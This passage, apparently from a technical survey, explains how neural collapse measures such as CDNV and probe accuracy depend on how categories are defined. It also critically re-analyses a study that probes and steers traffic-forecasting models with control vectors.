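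All these values of NC1 come from training data and training labels. So do the values in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, which dates the onset of collapse to when NC1 falls below 0.01. The loss does not reward collapse toward human-defined categories, so for those categories it is more informative to compute the measures at every layer and at several checkpoints, and to compare them with those of the untrained network. Anyone who then reports only the best layer should choose it using different examples from those used for the final score, because the best of many noisy scores is too high on average.

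## Choosing the categories to test for

Every measure of collapse takes two inputs, a set of hidden states and a way of sorting the examples into categories. Changing the sorting can change the result as much as changing the network. Suppose a driving dataset contains four equally common situations, fast or slow and turning left or right, and a network gives all examples of the same situation the same hidden state. The table shows how the CDNV for three ways of sorting the examples into two groups depends on where the network places these hidden states.

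| Placement of the hidden states | Fast vs slow | Left vs right | Fast-right and slow-left vs the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one for each speed | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Four corners of a square | 1/4 | 1/4 | infinite |
| Four corners of a regular tetrahedron | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The CDNV is infinite when both groups have the same mean. In the first row this happens because the hidden states contain no information about direction. On the square, the hidden states do contain the information needed for the third sorting, but the CDNV is still infinite because each group sits on one diagonal and the two diagonals share a midpoint. Saying that a network "has collapsed" is therefore incomplete without specifying the categories.

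### Crossed categories

Hidden states that have collapsed completely by speed cannot also separate left turns from right turns. If direction is independent of speed, NCC accuracy for direction falls to chance. Ben-Shaul and colleagues point out that without full collapse, many sortings can have high NCC accuracy at once, but only one of several crossed sortings can have a CDNV near zero.

The size of this trade-off follows from the variances. For a yes-or-no category with equally many examples on each side, let $s$ be the share of the total variance that lies between the two means. The squared distance between the means is four times the between-class variance, so the CDNV is $V=(1-s)/(4s)$, which gives $s=1/(1+4V)$. Independent categories account for separate parts of the variance, and their shares cannot add up to more than 1:

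$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+4V_i}\;\le\;1.$$

For two categories this simplifies to $V_1V_2\ge 1/16$. If speed has a CDNV of 0.01, direction has a CDNV of at least 6.25. If all k categories have the same CDNV, that value is at least (k−1)/4.

The corners of a cube reach this limit exactly. Let each of k independent yes-or-no features set one coordinate of the hidden state to 1 or −1. The means for the first feature are (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0), with a squared distance of 4. Each of the other k−1 coordinates adds a variance of 1 within both classes, so

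$$V=\frac{(k-1)+(k-1)}{2\cdot 4}=\frac{k-1}{4}.$$

With four features, the CDNV is 0.75 for each. Yet the first coordinate determines the first feature, so a linear probe is 100% accurate. NCC accuracy is also 100%, because an example's squared distance is k−1 to its own class mean and k+3 to the other. The directional CDNV is zero, as it was for speed and direction. No other arrangement could give all four features a lower CDNV at once, so a researcher who took 0.75 as a sign of poor structure would reject the best possible result. When several features matter, the directional CDNV or probe accuracy is a better target than a low full CDNV.

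Trained networks can represent different features along nearly perpendicular directions. Luthra and colleagues generated small images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size, and trained a network on them without labels. For each feature, they took the lines between its class means and compared their directions with those for the other features. The directions overlapped substantially before training, but the typical cosine between them soon fell to nearly zero.

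Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, approach the problem from the other side, asking which hidden states would let a linear probe learn every sorting that someone might later want. They first group inputs that no later task should tell apart, such as a photograph and a cropped copy of it. Later tasks may merge these finest groups but never split them. For M such groups, Dubois and his co-authors proved that the ideal hidden states meet three conditions:

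- all inputs in a group share one hidden state;
- a linear classifier can tell the groups apart;
- the hidden states span at least M−1 dimensions.

A simplex ETF with one corner per group satisfies all of them. The ideal network therefore collapses only onto the finest groups, and every coarser sorting remains linearly readable. In the driving example, the third sorting fails on the square because the square has only two dimensions, while the tetrahedron has the required three.

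The simplex ideal scores worse than the cube on named features. Four yes-or-no features produce 16 combinations, and in a simplex with 16 corners the CDNV for each feature is (16−2)/4 = 3.5, compared with 0.75 in the cube. The simplex also has to keep every other way of halving the 16 combinations readable, which is no use to someone who only wants to know about the four features. Dubois and colleagues expect that networks will not learn the ideal in practice.

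Another option is to treat each combination as its own category. The CDNV for the 16 combinations is 0 in both the cube and the simplex. But the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so 1,000 examples provide about 62 per combination with four features and about two with nine.

### Quantities cut into bins

Speed is continuous, so someone has to decide where "high speed" begins, as Taş and Wagner did in their driving study. Suppose a network encodes speed perfectly along a straight line, the examples are spread evenly along it, and a researcher cuts the line into bins of width w. The variance within each bin is w²/12, and the means of adjacent bins are w apart. The CDNV for two adjacent bins is therefore

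$$V=\frac{w^2/12+w^2/12}{2w^2}=\frac{1}{12}\approx 0.083.$$

The bin width cancels out, so finer bins do not lower the CDNV. The directional CDNV is also 1/12, because all the spread lies along the line between the means. NCC accuracy is still 100%, because the boundary between two equal bins is halfway between their means.

For evenly spread data, 1/12 is the best value a faithful encoding of speed can reach. A lower value would require the hidden states to cluster inside the bins, with gaps at the researcher's thresholds. This might happen if the network had been trained on those bins, but otherwise there is little reason to expect it.

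The average over all pairs of bins can fall below 1/12, because bins j steps apart have a CDNV of 1/(12j²). With the same hidden states, the average is 0.083 for two bins, 0.063 for three and 0.023 for ten. The within-class share of the variance also depends on the number of bins, C. It is 1/C², or 25% for two bins and 11% for three, so the same line fails the 20% threshold of Rangamani and colleagues with two bins and passes it with three. If the middle one of three bins is left out, the remaining two have a CDNV of 1/48. Results for binned quantities are therefore hard to interpret unless they include the values for adjacent bins and state which examples were left out.

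Unequal bins cause a different problem. If "low" means 0–10 km/h and "moderate" means 10–40 km/h, the class means are at 5 and 25, and their midpoint is 15. The nearest-class-center rule then assigns every speed between 10 and 15 to "low", misclassifying a sixth of the moderate examples. A linear probe can put its boundary at 10 and make no errors.

The effects of binning and crossed categories can also combine. If a network encodes speed and steering angle along perpendicular lines, with the same range and an even spread on both, and speed is divided into C bins, the CDNV for adjacent bins is (1+C²)/12. With three bins that is 0.83, even though the network encodes both quantities perfectly.

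The number of bins matters even more when researchers train on them. In *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, Son, Kim and Seo (2026) first trained the image-processing part of a robot's navigation system to arrange its hidden states by the direction of the goal, then trained the whole system to steer. They divided the 180 degrees in front of the robot into equal bins and ran 100 simulated trips on a route with several intersections. The robot reached the goal in 2% of trips with three bins, 74% with five and 50% with seven, compared with 48% without the first stage of training. Son, Kim and Seo argue that three bins are too coarse to separate different steering decisions, while with seven, small errors in the measured angle often put examples in the wrong bin. Such mislabelled examples would also add to the measured spread in a network not trained on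 the bins.

### Ordered categories and the encoding of labels

A simplex ETF puts slow, medium and fast at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Slow is then as far from medium as it is from fast, so the arrangement doesn't show which category belongs in the middle. For categories with a natural order, a better target is a line, or at least a curve, that passes through the class means in that order.

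The arrangement a network learns for its training labels depends on how the labels are written as numbers. Classifiers normally use one-hot encoding, in which three classes become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all equally far apart. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, studied other encodings in the unconstrained features model, a simplified model that treats hidden states as free variables and ignores the layers that produce them. For a squared-error loss and classes of equal size, they proved that the best hidden states collapse to one point per class under any encoding. The other properties of neural collapse don't hold under every encoding. For example, rotating the label vectors rotates the final layer's weights but leaves the class means unchanged, which breaks the alignment in NC3.

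Even with one-hot labels, the raw class means do not always form a simplex ETF. They do if the final layer's offsets $b_c$ are unconstrained, but without offsets they are at right angles to each other. Massion and colleagues show that subtracting the global mean turns the right-angled arrangement into a simplex ETF, so angles should always be computed from centred means.

Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression*, studied models designed for ordered labels. The last layer of such a model computes a single score $z=\langle w,h\rangle$, and fixed thresholds divide the range of scores into categories. They proved, again with free hidden states, that the best solution places each category at one point and all the points on one line in the correct order. The points fall on a line because moving a hidden state off it, at right angles to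 $w$, leaves the score unchanged but makes the hidden state longer, which the penalty on size discourages. They found the same pattern in experiments on five tabular datasets and on photographs of faces sorted into five-year age groups.

Their measure of how well the class means fit a line also works for categories that a network was never trained on. If u is the direction of length 1 along which the class means vary most, the measure is

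$$\frac{\sum_c \big\|(\mu_c-\mu_G)-\langle u,\mu_c-\mu_G\rangle\,u\big\|^2}{\sum_c\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2}.$$

This measure is 0 when the category means lie on a line and (C−2)/(C−1) when the means of C categories form a simplex ETF, which is 1/2 for three categories and 3/4 for five. It is always 0 for two categories. It also doesn't show whether the means are in the right order, which requires checking their positions along u separately.

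The navigation experiments offer some evidence that the arrangement matters in practice. Son and colleagues compared training toward a line with training toward a simplex ETF. On the route with several intersections, the robot succeeded in 74% of trips with the line and 40% with the simplex. At an indoor intersection, it succeeded in 91% with the line and 12% with the simplex. However, the simplex training never reached its target. With six categories, all cosines should have been −0.2, but they ranged from −0.70 to 0.16. The line training also included a penalty on spread away from the line, and its success rate dropped to 45% without that penalty. The comparison therefore favours the whole line-training method over the simplex training, but it is a weak test of the two geometries.

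Son and his co-authors had similar trouble with eight categories defined by the signs of three numbers: the robot's relative x and y position and its heading. The angles between class means never became equal. These categories correspond to the corners of a cube, and the cosines between corners, measured from the cube's center, are 1/3, −1/3 and −1. For each corner, the cosines with the other seven average −1/7, which is the cosine between every pair of classes in an eight-class simplex ETF, but a network that keeps the three numbers on separate axes cannot make all the cosines equal.

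### Collapse without categories

Networks that predict quantities show a form of collapse that can be tested for without dividing the quantities into bins. For *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six datasets. In one, the networks predicted the driver's speed and steering angle from driving simulator images. When a network predicted n numbers, its last hidden states ended up near an n-dimensional subspace, which is a line for speed alone and a plane for speed and steering angle. This happened only with weight decay, though a small amount was enough.

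Within that subspace the hidden states do not gather at a few points. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, describe them as preserving the covariance of the targets, so that they vary together in the same way as the quantities themselves. Rangamani and Unal also found this kind of collapse in several layers below the last one, and proposed a regression counterpart for each of the four classification properties. Their counterpart to variability collapse, for t target quantities, is

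$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top\Sigma_T U)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where the columns of U are the t directions in which the hidden states vary most. It is the share of the variance that lies outside those directions. A second measure compares the arrangement of the hidden states with that of the targets, ignoring rotation and scale. A third is the error of the best linear prediction of the targets from the hidden states, which should be close to the error of the whole network.

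For a quantity that the network was never trained to predict, the variance share has the same weakness as the full CDNV, in that it counts all other information as noise. It may also pick out directions unrelated to the quantity. The error of a linear prediction on held-out data avoids both problems and needs no thresholds. Bins are then needed only for questions about the named categories themselves, such as whether the network represents "stationary" as a separate state from "slow".

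### Coarse and fine categories

Some categories are nested, as when sharks and trout both count as fish. Full collapse onto the coarse categories erases the fine ones, but full collapse onto the fine categories keeps the coarse ones readable. The CDNV for the coarse categories can nevertheless be high. Suppose the fine categories have collapsed to a simplex ETF and each coarse category contains m of them. Shifting and rescaling all hidden states does not change the CDNV, so by the result of Massion and colleagues one can replace the simplex with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The mean of m such vectors has a squared length of 1/m. The variance within a coarse category is then 1−1/m and the squared distance between two coarse means is 2/m, which gives

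$$V=\frac{1-1/m}{2/m}=\frac{m-1}{2}.$$

If a network has fully collapsed on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) for the dataset's 20 superclasses of five is 2, and the nearest class-center (NCC) accuracy is 100%. Random groups of five would give the same result, so only a CDNV below 2 would indicate that the network places related classes closer together than unrelated ones.

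### Unequal and correlated categories

When some training labels are much rarer than others, the hidden states within each class usually still converge, but the class means no longer have equal lengths and angles, according to the review of earlier work in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives a more general arrangement, assuming that the hidden states can be optimized freely and that regularization is very weak. This arrangement can be computed from the matrix of labels, and the paper's experiments confirmed that trained networks converge to it.

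Severe imbalance can make rare classes indistinguishable. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) considers a dataset with some large classes and some small ones. As the ratio of large to small class sizes grows, the final layer's weight vectors for the small classes turn toward each other, and beyond a certain ratio they become identical. The network then gives all the small classes equal probability for any input. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives the exact threshold, which depends on the number of examples and the strength of regularization. These theorems concern training labels and do not predict what happens to a rare human-defined category that never enters the loss.

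Imbalance in the examples used for measuring is a separate problem that the researcher can often correct. If 90% of cars drive straight, a probe that always predicts "straight" is 90% accurate. Averaging the accuracies for each category lowers this to 50%.

Correlated categories are harder to notice. Suppose 90% of fast cars drive straight and 90% of slow cars turn. A network's hidden state is 1 for driving straight and −1 for turning, whatever the speed. With equal numbers of fast and slow cars, the class means for speed are 0.8 and −0.8, and the variance within each class is 0.36. The CDNV for speed is 0.36/2.56, or about 0.14, and NCC accuracy is 90%, although the network does not encode speed. With equal numbers of all four combinations of speed and direction, the two class means are the same and accuracy falls to 50%.

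Similar distortions occur in networks trained on examples with several labels each, such as photographs tagged both "sky" and "cloud". Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, proved under certain assumptions that the mean for examples with two labels is a scaled average of the means for the two single labels. Ma, Yang and colleagues showed that this average holds only in special, symmetric cases. When some labels occur more often than others, each single-label mean gets a weight that depends on the label counts. If two labels always occur together, measurements on those examples cannot determine which of the two labels the hidden states encode.

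### What to fix before measuring

- Define the categories before looking at the hidden states, including the thresholds, the units and any examples to be left out.
- Decide whether the network should encode one set of categories or several at once. For several, use the directional CDNV or probe accuracy as the main measure.
- For ordered categories, test for a line. For continuous quantities, consider a linear prediction without bins.
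- Sample equal numbers of each combination of categories, and list the combinations that are too rare for this.
- Calculate the CDNV that a perfect encoding would have: (k−1)/4 for k crossed yes-or-no features, 1/12 for adjacent equal bins of an evenly spread quantity, and (m−1)/2 for coarse categories made up of m equally distant fine ones.

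## A full application: models that predict traffic

Taş and Wagner, who proposed neural collapse as a metric of interpretability, applied it to models that forecast traffic. They sorted recorded motion into named categories, measured how well the models' hidden states separate them, and used the differences between categories to change the forecasts. They conclude that the models likely show "neural collapse toward interpretable features". Their results support the weaker conclusion that at least one model encodes speed in a form that a linear probe can read and that affects its forecasts.

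### The forecasting models

A motion forecasting model uses a road user's recent movement, a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights to predict where the road user will go next. Taş and Wagner studied three such models: RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR. All three are transformers, networks that combine inputs through a mechanism called attention. For each road user, they output six possible paths, each with a confidence score. RedMotion is the researchers' own earlier model. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2026), is based on that work and three other papers.

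The loss rewards accurate positions and confidences, and for HPTR also accurate headings and velocities. It contains no term for named categories such as "high speed" or "turning left". However, the models receive past positions, orientation, speed and acceleration as input, and this information defines most of the categories.

The data come from two public collections of recorded traffic. Models trained on the Waymo Open Motion dataset receive 1.1 seconds of past movement in 11 steps, and models trained on Argoverse 2 Forecasting receive 5 seconds in 50 steps. The hidden states have 128 numbers per time step and come from the motion encoder, the part of the model that processes past movement. In RedMotion, this part processes only the movement of the road user whose path the model is predicting. Wayformer mixes movement with map data from its first attention layer onward, so Taş and Wagner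 took its hidden states from the small three-layer network that prepares the motion data before that layer.

### From recorded motion to named classes

The study uses four features: speed, acceleration, direction and agent type. Agent type has the classes vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The table gives the rules for the other three features and the share of examples in each class.

| Feature | Class | Rule | Waymo | Argoverse 2 |
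|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | backwards | below 0 km/h | 4% | 24% |
| | low | 0–25 km/h | 62% | 53% |
| | moderate | 25–50 km/h | 21% | 18% |
| | high | above 50 km/h | 13% | 4% |
| Acceleration | decelerating | distance ratio below 0.9 | 12% | 31% |
| | constant | distance ratio 0.9–1.1 | 65% | 17% |
| | accelerating | distance ratio above 1.1 | 23% | 52% |
| Direction | stationary | not moving | 28% | 51% |
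| | straight | total turn below 15° | 49% | 26% |
| | right | larger turn to the right | 12% | 12% |
| | left | larger turn to the left | 11% | 11% |

The distance ratio is the distance a road user covered divided by the distance it would have covered at its initial speed. Under steady acceleration $a$ from speed $v$ over a time $T$, the ratio is $1 + aT/(2v)$. A ratio of 1.1 therefore means the speed rose by 20%.

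This rule fails for stationary road users, because the ratio divides by a number close to zero. In Argoverse 2, 51% of the examples are stationary but only 17% have constant speed, so at least a third must be classed as both stationary and either accelerating or decelerating. The figure of 24% for road users moving backwards is just as implausible. Many of them are probably parked cars whose speed was wrongly measured as slightly negative.

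The hidden states fit this explanation. Taş and Wagner published the distances between the means of all 14 classes, as fractions of the largest distance. In Argoverse 2, "backwards" and "stationary" are the closest of all 91 pairs, at 0.026. If measurement error determines whether a parked car is labeled "low" or "backwards", separating the two does not help a model forecast traffic, and even a good probe will make mistakes.

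### How accurate the probes are

Taş and Wagner attached a linear probe for each feature and blocked its gradients from reaching the forecasting model, so training the probes did not change the model's weights. The table gives the approximate range of the published accuracy curves on validation data, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The Waymo curves are for RedMotion, and the Argoverse 2 curves cover all three models.

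| Feature | Waymo, guessing | Waymo, probe | Argoverse 2, guessing | Argoverse 2, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 62% | 91–95% | 53% | 70–76% |
| Acceleration | 65% | 76–80% | 52% | 55–70% |
| Direction | 49% | 70–80% | 51% | 75–80% |
| Agent type | – | 99.8–100% | – | 94–100% |

For speed on Waymo, RedMotion's probe reached 94.5% accuracy, making about 85% fewer errors than always guessing "low". For acceleration on Waymo, accuracy was 80%, which means only about 42% fewer errors than guessing. Agent type has the highest accuracy, but Taş and Wagner don't give its class shares, so the gain over guessing is unknown.

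The overall accuracy for direction could hide poor recognition of turns. In Waymo, 76.5% of the examples are stationary or straight, so a probe that classified all of these correctly and recognised only 15% of the turns would also reach 80%. Similarly, "low" and "backwards" together make up more than 77% of Argoverse 2, so a probe could reach 75% for speed without recognising any examples of moderate or high speed. Accuracies for each class would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

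Two results suggest that the categories are easy to read from the input. RedMotion's encoder has three modules, each a group of layers, and on Waymo the probes did about as well after the first module as after the third. Wayformer's hidden states come from a small network that runs before any attention layer, yet its probes scored about as well as those on the other two models, and slightly better for acceleration. If training had gradually organised the hidden states around these categories, we would expect probes on deeper layers to have a clearer advantage. A probe on the raw motion data would show how much the encoder adds.

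The rise in accuracy during training is also hard to interpret. The probes start untrained and improve along with the forecasting model, so their scores could rise even if the hidden states stopped changing. Training new probes on frozen copies of the model from different points in training would separate the two effects.

Taş and Wagner also checked for representation collapse, using the standard deviation of the normalised hidden states. RedMotion and HPTR came close to the maximum of 0.088 for 128 dimensions. Wayformer scored lower, which they attribute to its simpler motion encoder.

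### Class-distance normalized variance

The class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) is a stricter test than probe accuracy. For RedMotion on Waymo, Taş and Wagner report a within-class variance of 10.68 and a "mean distance norm" of 11.24, which gives a CDNV of 0.95. On Argoverse 2, the values are 5.73 and 2.32, for a CDNV of 2.46. They suggest the CDNV is higher on Argoverse 2 because its five seconds of past movement allow more variety than Waymo's 1.1 seconds.

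Both values are far from zero. For two equally common classes, a CDNV of 0.95 means that 79% of the variance lies within the classes, and a CDNV of 2.46 means that 91% does. Rangamani and colleagues counted a layer as collapsed only when this share was below 20%.

A high CDNV is not necessarily a defect in the model. Four independent yes-or-no features cannot all have a CDNV below 0.75, so hidden states that encode several features well could easily score 0.95. But it is misleading to describe such hidden states as collapsed toward each feature.

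The paper does not specify which of the four features the CDNV values describe, and the CDNV can differ greatly between features. On Waymo, the distance between the class means for low and high speed is 0.591 of the largest distance between any two classes. For left and right turns it is 0.115. The CDNV divides by the squared distance, so with the same spread within the classes it would be 26 times higher for left and right turns than for low and high speed.

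It is also unclear whether the "distance norms" in the paper are already squared. The term would normally mean the distance itself, but the paper's formula divides by the squared distance between means. The published CDNVs of 0.95 and 2.46 follow from the formula only if 11.24 and 2.32 are squared distances. If they are not, the correct CDNVs are about 0.08 and 1.06, and the Waymo result would be much better evidence of clustering. Taş and Wagner released their code, so other researchers could recompute the CDNV for each feature.

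### Building the control vectors

A control vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a hidden state to change a named feature of the model's output. Taş and Wagner built one for each of four pairs of opposing classes: low and high speed, decelerating and accelerating, left and right, and pedestrian and vehicle.

1. Collect examples of both classes and record their hidden states after the third module, at the last time step before the forecast begins.
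2. Subtract the hidden states of one class from those of the other, example by example.
3. Apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, to these differences. The first direction is the control vector $v$.
4. While the model makes a forecast, add a multiple of $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at every time step:

$$h' = h + \tau v.$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength and sign of the change. For speed, a positive $\tau$ should make the predicted movement faster and a negative $\tau$ slower. The extra computation adds about 1 millisecond to a 50-millisecond forecast.

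They also built vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state with a few active units and then reconstructs the hidden state from them. For these vectors, they computed the differences and the principal component from these units' activities, then converted the result back into the 128 dimensions of the hidden state. Of the six sizes they tried, from 16 to 512 units, 128 units worked best.

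### Effects on forecast speed

To test the speed vectors, Taş and Wagner varied $\tau$ and measured the percentage change in forecast speed, within a range of ±50%. The table lists the main results, all for RedMotion. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Dataset | Opposing classes | Module | Sparse autoencoder | Pearson correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
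| Waymo | low, high | third | no | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Waymo | low, high | third | yes | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Waymo | low, high | second | yes | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| Waymo | low, high | first | yes | 0.959 | 0.654 |
| Waymo | low, moderate | third | yes | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Waymo | moderate, high | third | yes | 0.355 | −0.734 |
| Argoverse 2 | low, moderate | third | no | 0.877 | 0.275 |

On Waymo, the vector from low to high speed changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to $\tau$. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that changing the hidden states in this direction changes the forecast, whereas a probe can succeed using information that the model never uses.

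R² normally measures how well a straight line fits. For the best-fitting line it equals the square of the Pearson correlation, but the published values do not follow this rule. A vector made with a different kind of autoencoder had a correlation of 0.991, whose square is 0.98, but an R² of −0.057. Taş and Wagner explain that $\tau$ had to be about 100 times smaller for this vector. Their R² therefore also depends on the scale of $\tau$. The sparse autoencoder happens to give a convenient scale, on which $\tau = -50$ slows the forecast by roughly 50%. The advantage of its vector over the plain one is small in any case.

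Speed is the only feature for which Taş and Wagner measured how reliably a vector has its intended effect. For the other features, the evidence consists of individual scenes. In one, the acceleration vector made a car brake hard at an intersection with $\tau = -20$ and speed up moderately with $\tau = 100$. In another scene, the speed vector made a car go faster before a right turn, and the forecast switched to a different route that still followed the lanes. These examples suggest that the changed forecasts remain plausible.

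### The test on slowed traffic

Taş and Wagner then used the speed vector to correct forecasts for traffic slower than in the training data. They took the first half of each true future path in the Waymo validation data and stretched it over the full forecast period, which halved the speed. The recorded past stayed the same, so the unmodified model predicted that road users would continue at their usual speeds.

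The average displacement error measures how far the predicted positions are from the true ones, using the closest of the six paths. It was 3.271 without a control vector and fell 64%, to 1.174, with $\tau = -50$. The miss rate, the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one, fell from 58% to 24%. With $\tau = -30$ and $\tau = -70$ the errors were 1.685 and 1.808, so the control vector also helped at these less effective strengths.

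The result confirms that the vector controls speed across many scenes. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would handle an unfamiliar city or driving style, because Taş and Wagner created the slowdown themselves and chose $\tau = -50$ to match it. A much simpler correction, which needs no access to the hidden states, would be to stretch the first half of each predicted path the way they stretched the true paths. They did not compare the two methods.

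### Whether each vector matches its name

The control vectors for speed, acceleration and agent type are nearly parallel, whereas they would be expected to point in clearly different directions if these were separate features in the hidden states. Without the autoencoder, the speed vector is 11.5° from the acceleration vector and 10.9° from the agent vector, and the acceleration and agent vectors are 6.8° apart. An angle of 11.5° corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, so adding the acceleration vector is almost the same as adding the speed vector. The braking car at the intersection is therefore weak evidence for a separate acceleration feature.

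Taş and Wagner regard the small angles as expected, since higher speed, acceleration and a change from pedestrian to vehicle all lead to faster movement. They put the average speed in Waymo at about 5 km/h for pedestrians and 43 km/h for vehicles, so the categories overlap, with almost every pedestrian in the low-speed class.

The published distances between class means point to another cause. They make it possible to calculate the angle between two lines that each join a pair of class means, using the identity

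$$(\mu_a-\mu_b)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_d)=\tfrac12\Big(\|\mu_a-\mu_d\|^2+\|\mu_b-\mu_c\|^2-\|\mu_a-\mu_c\|^2-\|\mu_b-\mu_d\|^2\Big).$$

For speed and acceleration on Waymo, let $a$ be accelerating, $b$ decelerating, $c$ high speed and $d$ low speed. The right-hand side is then ½(0.209² + 0.672² − 0.467² − 0.178²) = 0.123. Dividing by the product of the two lines' lengths, 0.277 and 0.591, gives a cosine of 0.75 and an angle of 41°. The table compares angles calculated this way with the angles between the control vectors.

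| Features | Between control vectors | Between lines joining class means |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 41° |
| Speed and agent type | 10.9° | 79° |
| Acceleration and agent type | 6.8° | 83° |
| Speed and direction | 122.6° | 110° |

If both columns describe the same hidden states, the class means distinguish the features much better than the control vectors do. The line from the pedestrian mean to the vehicle mean is almost perpendicular to the line from the low-speed mean to the high-speed mean, but the two control vectors are nearly the same.

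Principal component analysis can produce this result because it finds the direction along which the differences between examples vary most, which may not be the direction that distinguishes the two classes. If speed causes most of the variation in the hidden states, pairs of pedestrians and vehicles will also differ mostly in speed, and the analysis will return a speed vector. Standard versions of the method begin by subtracting the average difference, which is the vector between the class means. Using that average as the control vector, or pairing examples that differ in only one feature, would better test whether the model encodes acceleration and agent type separately.

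The direction vector has a related problem. A vector that changed only direction would be at 90° to the speed vector, but the measured angle is 122.6°, so moving toward "right" also moves the hidden state toward lower speed. In the published example, the left vector makes a left-turning car speed up, and a strong right vector makes it stop. Taş and Wagner suggest that the car speeds up because drivers accelerate out of curves, and that it stops because the right vector cancels the left turn and leaves an apparently stationary past. The overlap with speed is a simpler explanation for both effects.

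### Probe accuracy and control

Taş and Wagner argue that control vectors work precisely only if the hidden states separate the classes well, so higher probe accuracy makes better control possible. They support this by comparing two RedMotion models that each forecast 8 seconds of movement from the previous 1.1 seconds. The Waymo model had a probe accuracy of 94.5% for speed and an R² of 0.969. The Argoverse 2 model had a probe accuracy of 75.3% and an R² of 0.275, and its control vector could not slow the forecast movement by more than 3%.

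Two models are too few to establish a relationship, and these two were also trained on different datasets. The Waymo vector runs from low to high speed. The Argoverse 2 vector runs from low to moderate speed because using low and high speed "did not yield good results" on that dataset, where only 4% of examples have high speed. The dubious "backwards" class probably lowers probe accuracy on Argoverse 2, and the large number of stationary road users may limit how much any vector can slow traffic. The dataset could therefore cause both low scores without one causing the other.

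Comparisons within the Waymo model avoid most of these differences and do not show the same pattern. Probe accuracy is similar after all three modules, but R² rises from 0.654 for a vector applied after the first module to 0.984 after the third. Part of that gap comes from the scale of $\tau$, since the correlation rises only from 0.959 to 0.993. A change made after the first module also passes through more layers that can distort it before it reaches the forecast. Separable classes may still be necessary for good control, but this comparison shows that they are not sufficient.

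The choice of opposing classes has an even larger effect. When the classes are moderate and high speed, the correlation drops to 0.355 and R² to −0.734, although the model and its overall probe accuracy are the same. If the model encoded speed along a straight line, the vector from moderate to high speed would point in the same direction as the one from low to moderate speed and should work as well.

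The distances between the class means show that the line bends. On Waymo, the distance is 0.547 from low to moderate speed, 0.229 from moderate to high, and 0.591 from low to high. Since 0.547² + 0.229² = 0.352 and 0.591² = 0.349, the three means form almost exactly a right triangle, with the step from moderate to high perpendicular to the step from low to moderate. Moderate and high speed may therefore be easy to separate, but along a different direction from the one that makes forecasts faster.

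A stronger test would be to save copies of one model during training, fit the same kind of speed vector to each copy, and check whether control improves as probe accuracy rises. This would keep the dataset and the classes constant. On Waymo, however, probe accuracy for speed rose only from about 91% to 95% over the plotted part of training, so a trend would be hard to see clearly.

### Whether the models show neural collapse

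Being able to control speed shows that the hidden states have a useful direction, but it does not require them to form clusters. A probe and a control vector would also work if the model encoded speed evenly along a line, so the main positive results could occur without any collapse.

Taş and Wagner report one CDNV value per dataset, so their results don't show whether it fell during training, as it would under neural collapse. They also did not test whether the class means become equally far apart. The published distances on Waymo range from 0.074 to 1 across all features, and from 0.229 to 0.992 among the four speed classes alone, far from the equal distances of a simplex.

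Taş and Wagner word the claim differently in different versions of the work. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, they name neural collapse as the phenomenon their method draws on. In the abstract of the final 2025 version, they no longer mention neural collapse, and take high probe accuracy as a sign of "latent space regularities with functionally important directions". The later wording describes the results for speed better, although the main text still has a section on neural collapse as a metric of interpretability. On their project page, they still describe a high degree of neural collapse, but acknowledge that they measured only probe accuracy and CDNV.

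## Image models and robot policies that were never given the categories

The traffic models of Taş and Wagner receive speed and position as input, so a probe for "high speed" may recover little more than the input. Photographs are a harder test, because no single pixel separates a shark from a trout. If a network trained without labels groups photographs by the kind of object they show, the grouping must come from the network's own computation. Researchers have looked for such groupings in image models trained without labels and in robot policies trained to copy an expert.

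### Clustering by image and by class

Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, mostly with a self-supervised method called VICReg. Its loss has two terms. The invariance term is the squared distance between the network's outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The regularization term penalizes output coordinates that vary too little across images or are correlated with one another. Neither term uses the labels for the dataset's 100 classes.

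The experiment measured collapse toward individual images by making 100 altered copies of each of 500 training images and treating every image as its own class. The network trained without labels had an NCC accuracy of close to 100% on these classes and about 41% on the 100 object classes, measured on the training images. A network trained with labels reached 100% on the object classes for the training images, but scored slightly below the network trained without labels on test images. Part of that reversal comes from the altered copies, since adding them to the supervised training raised its test accuracy considerably.

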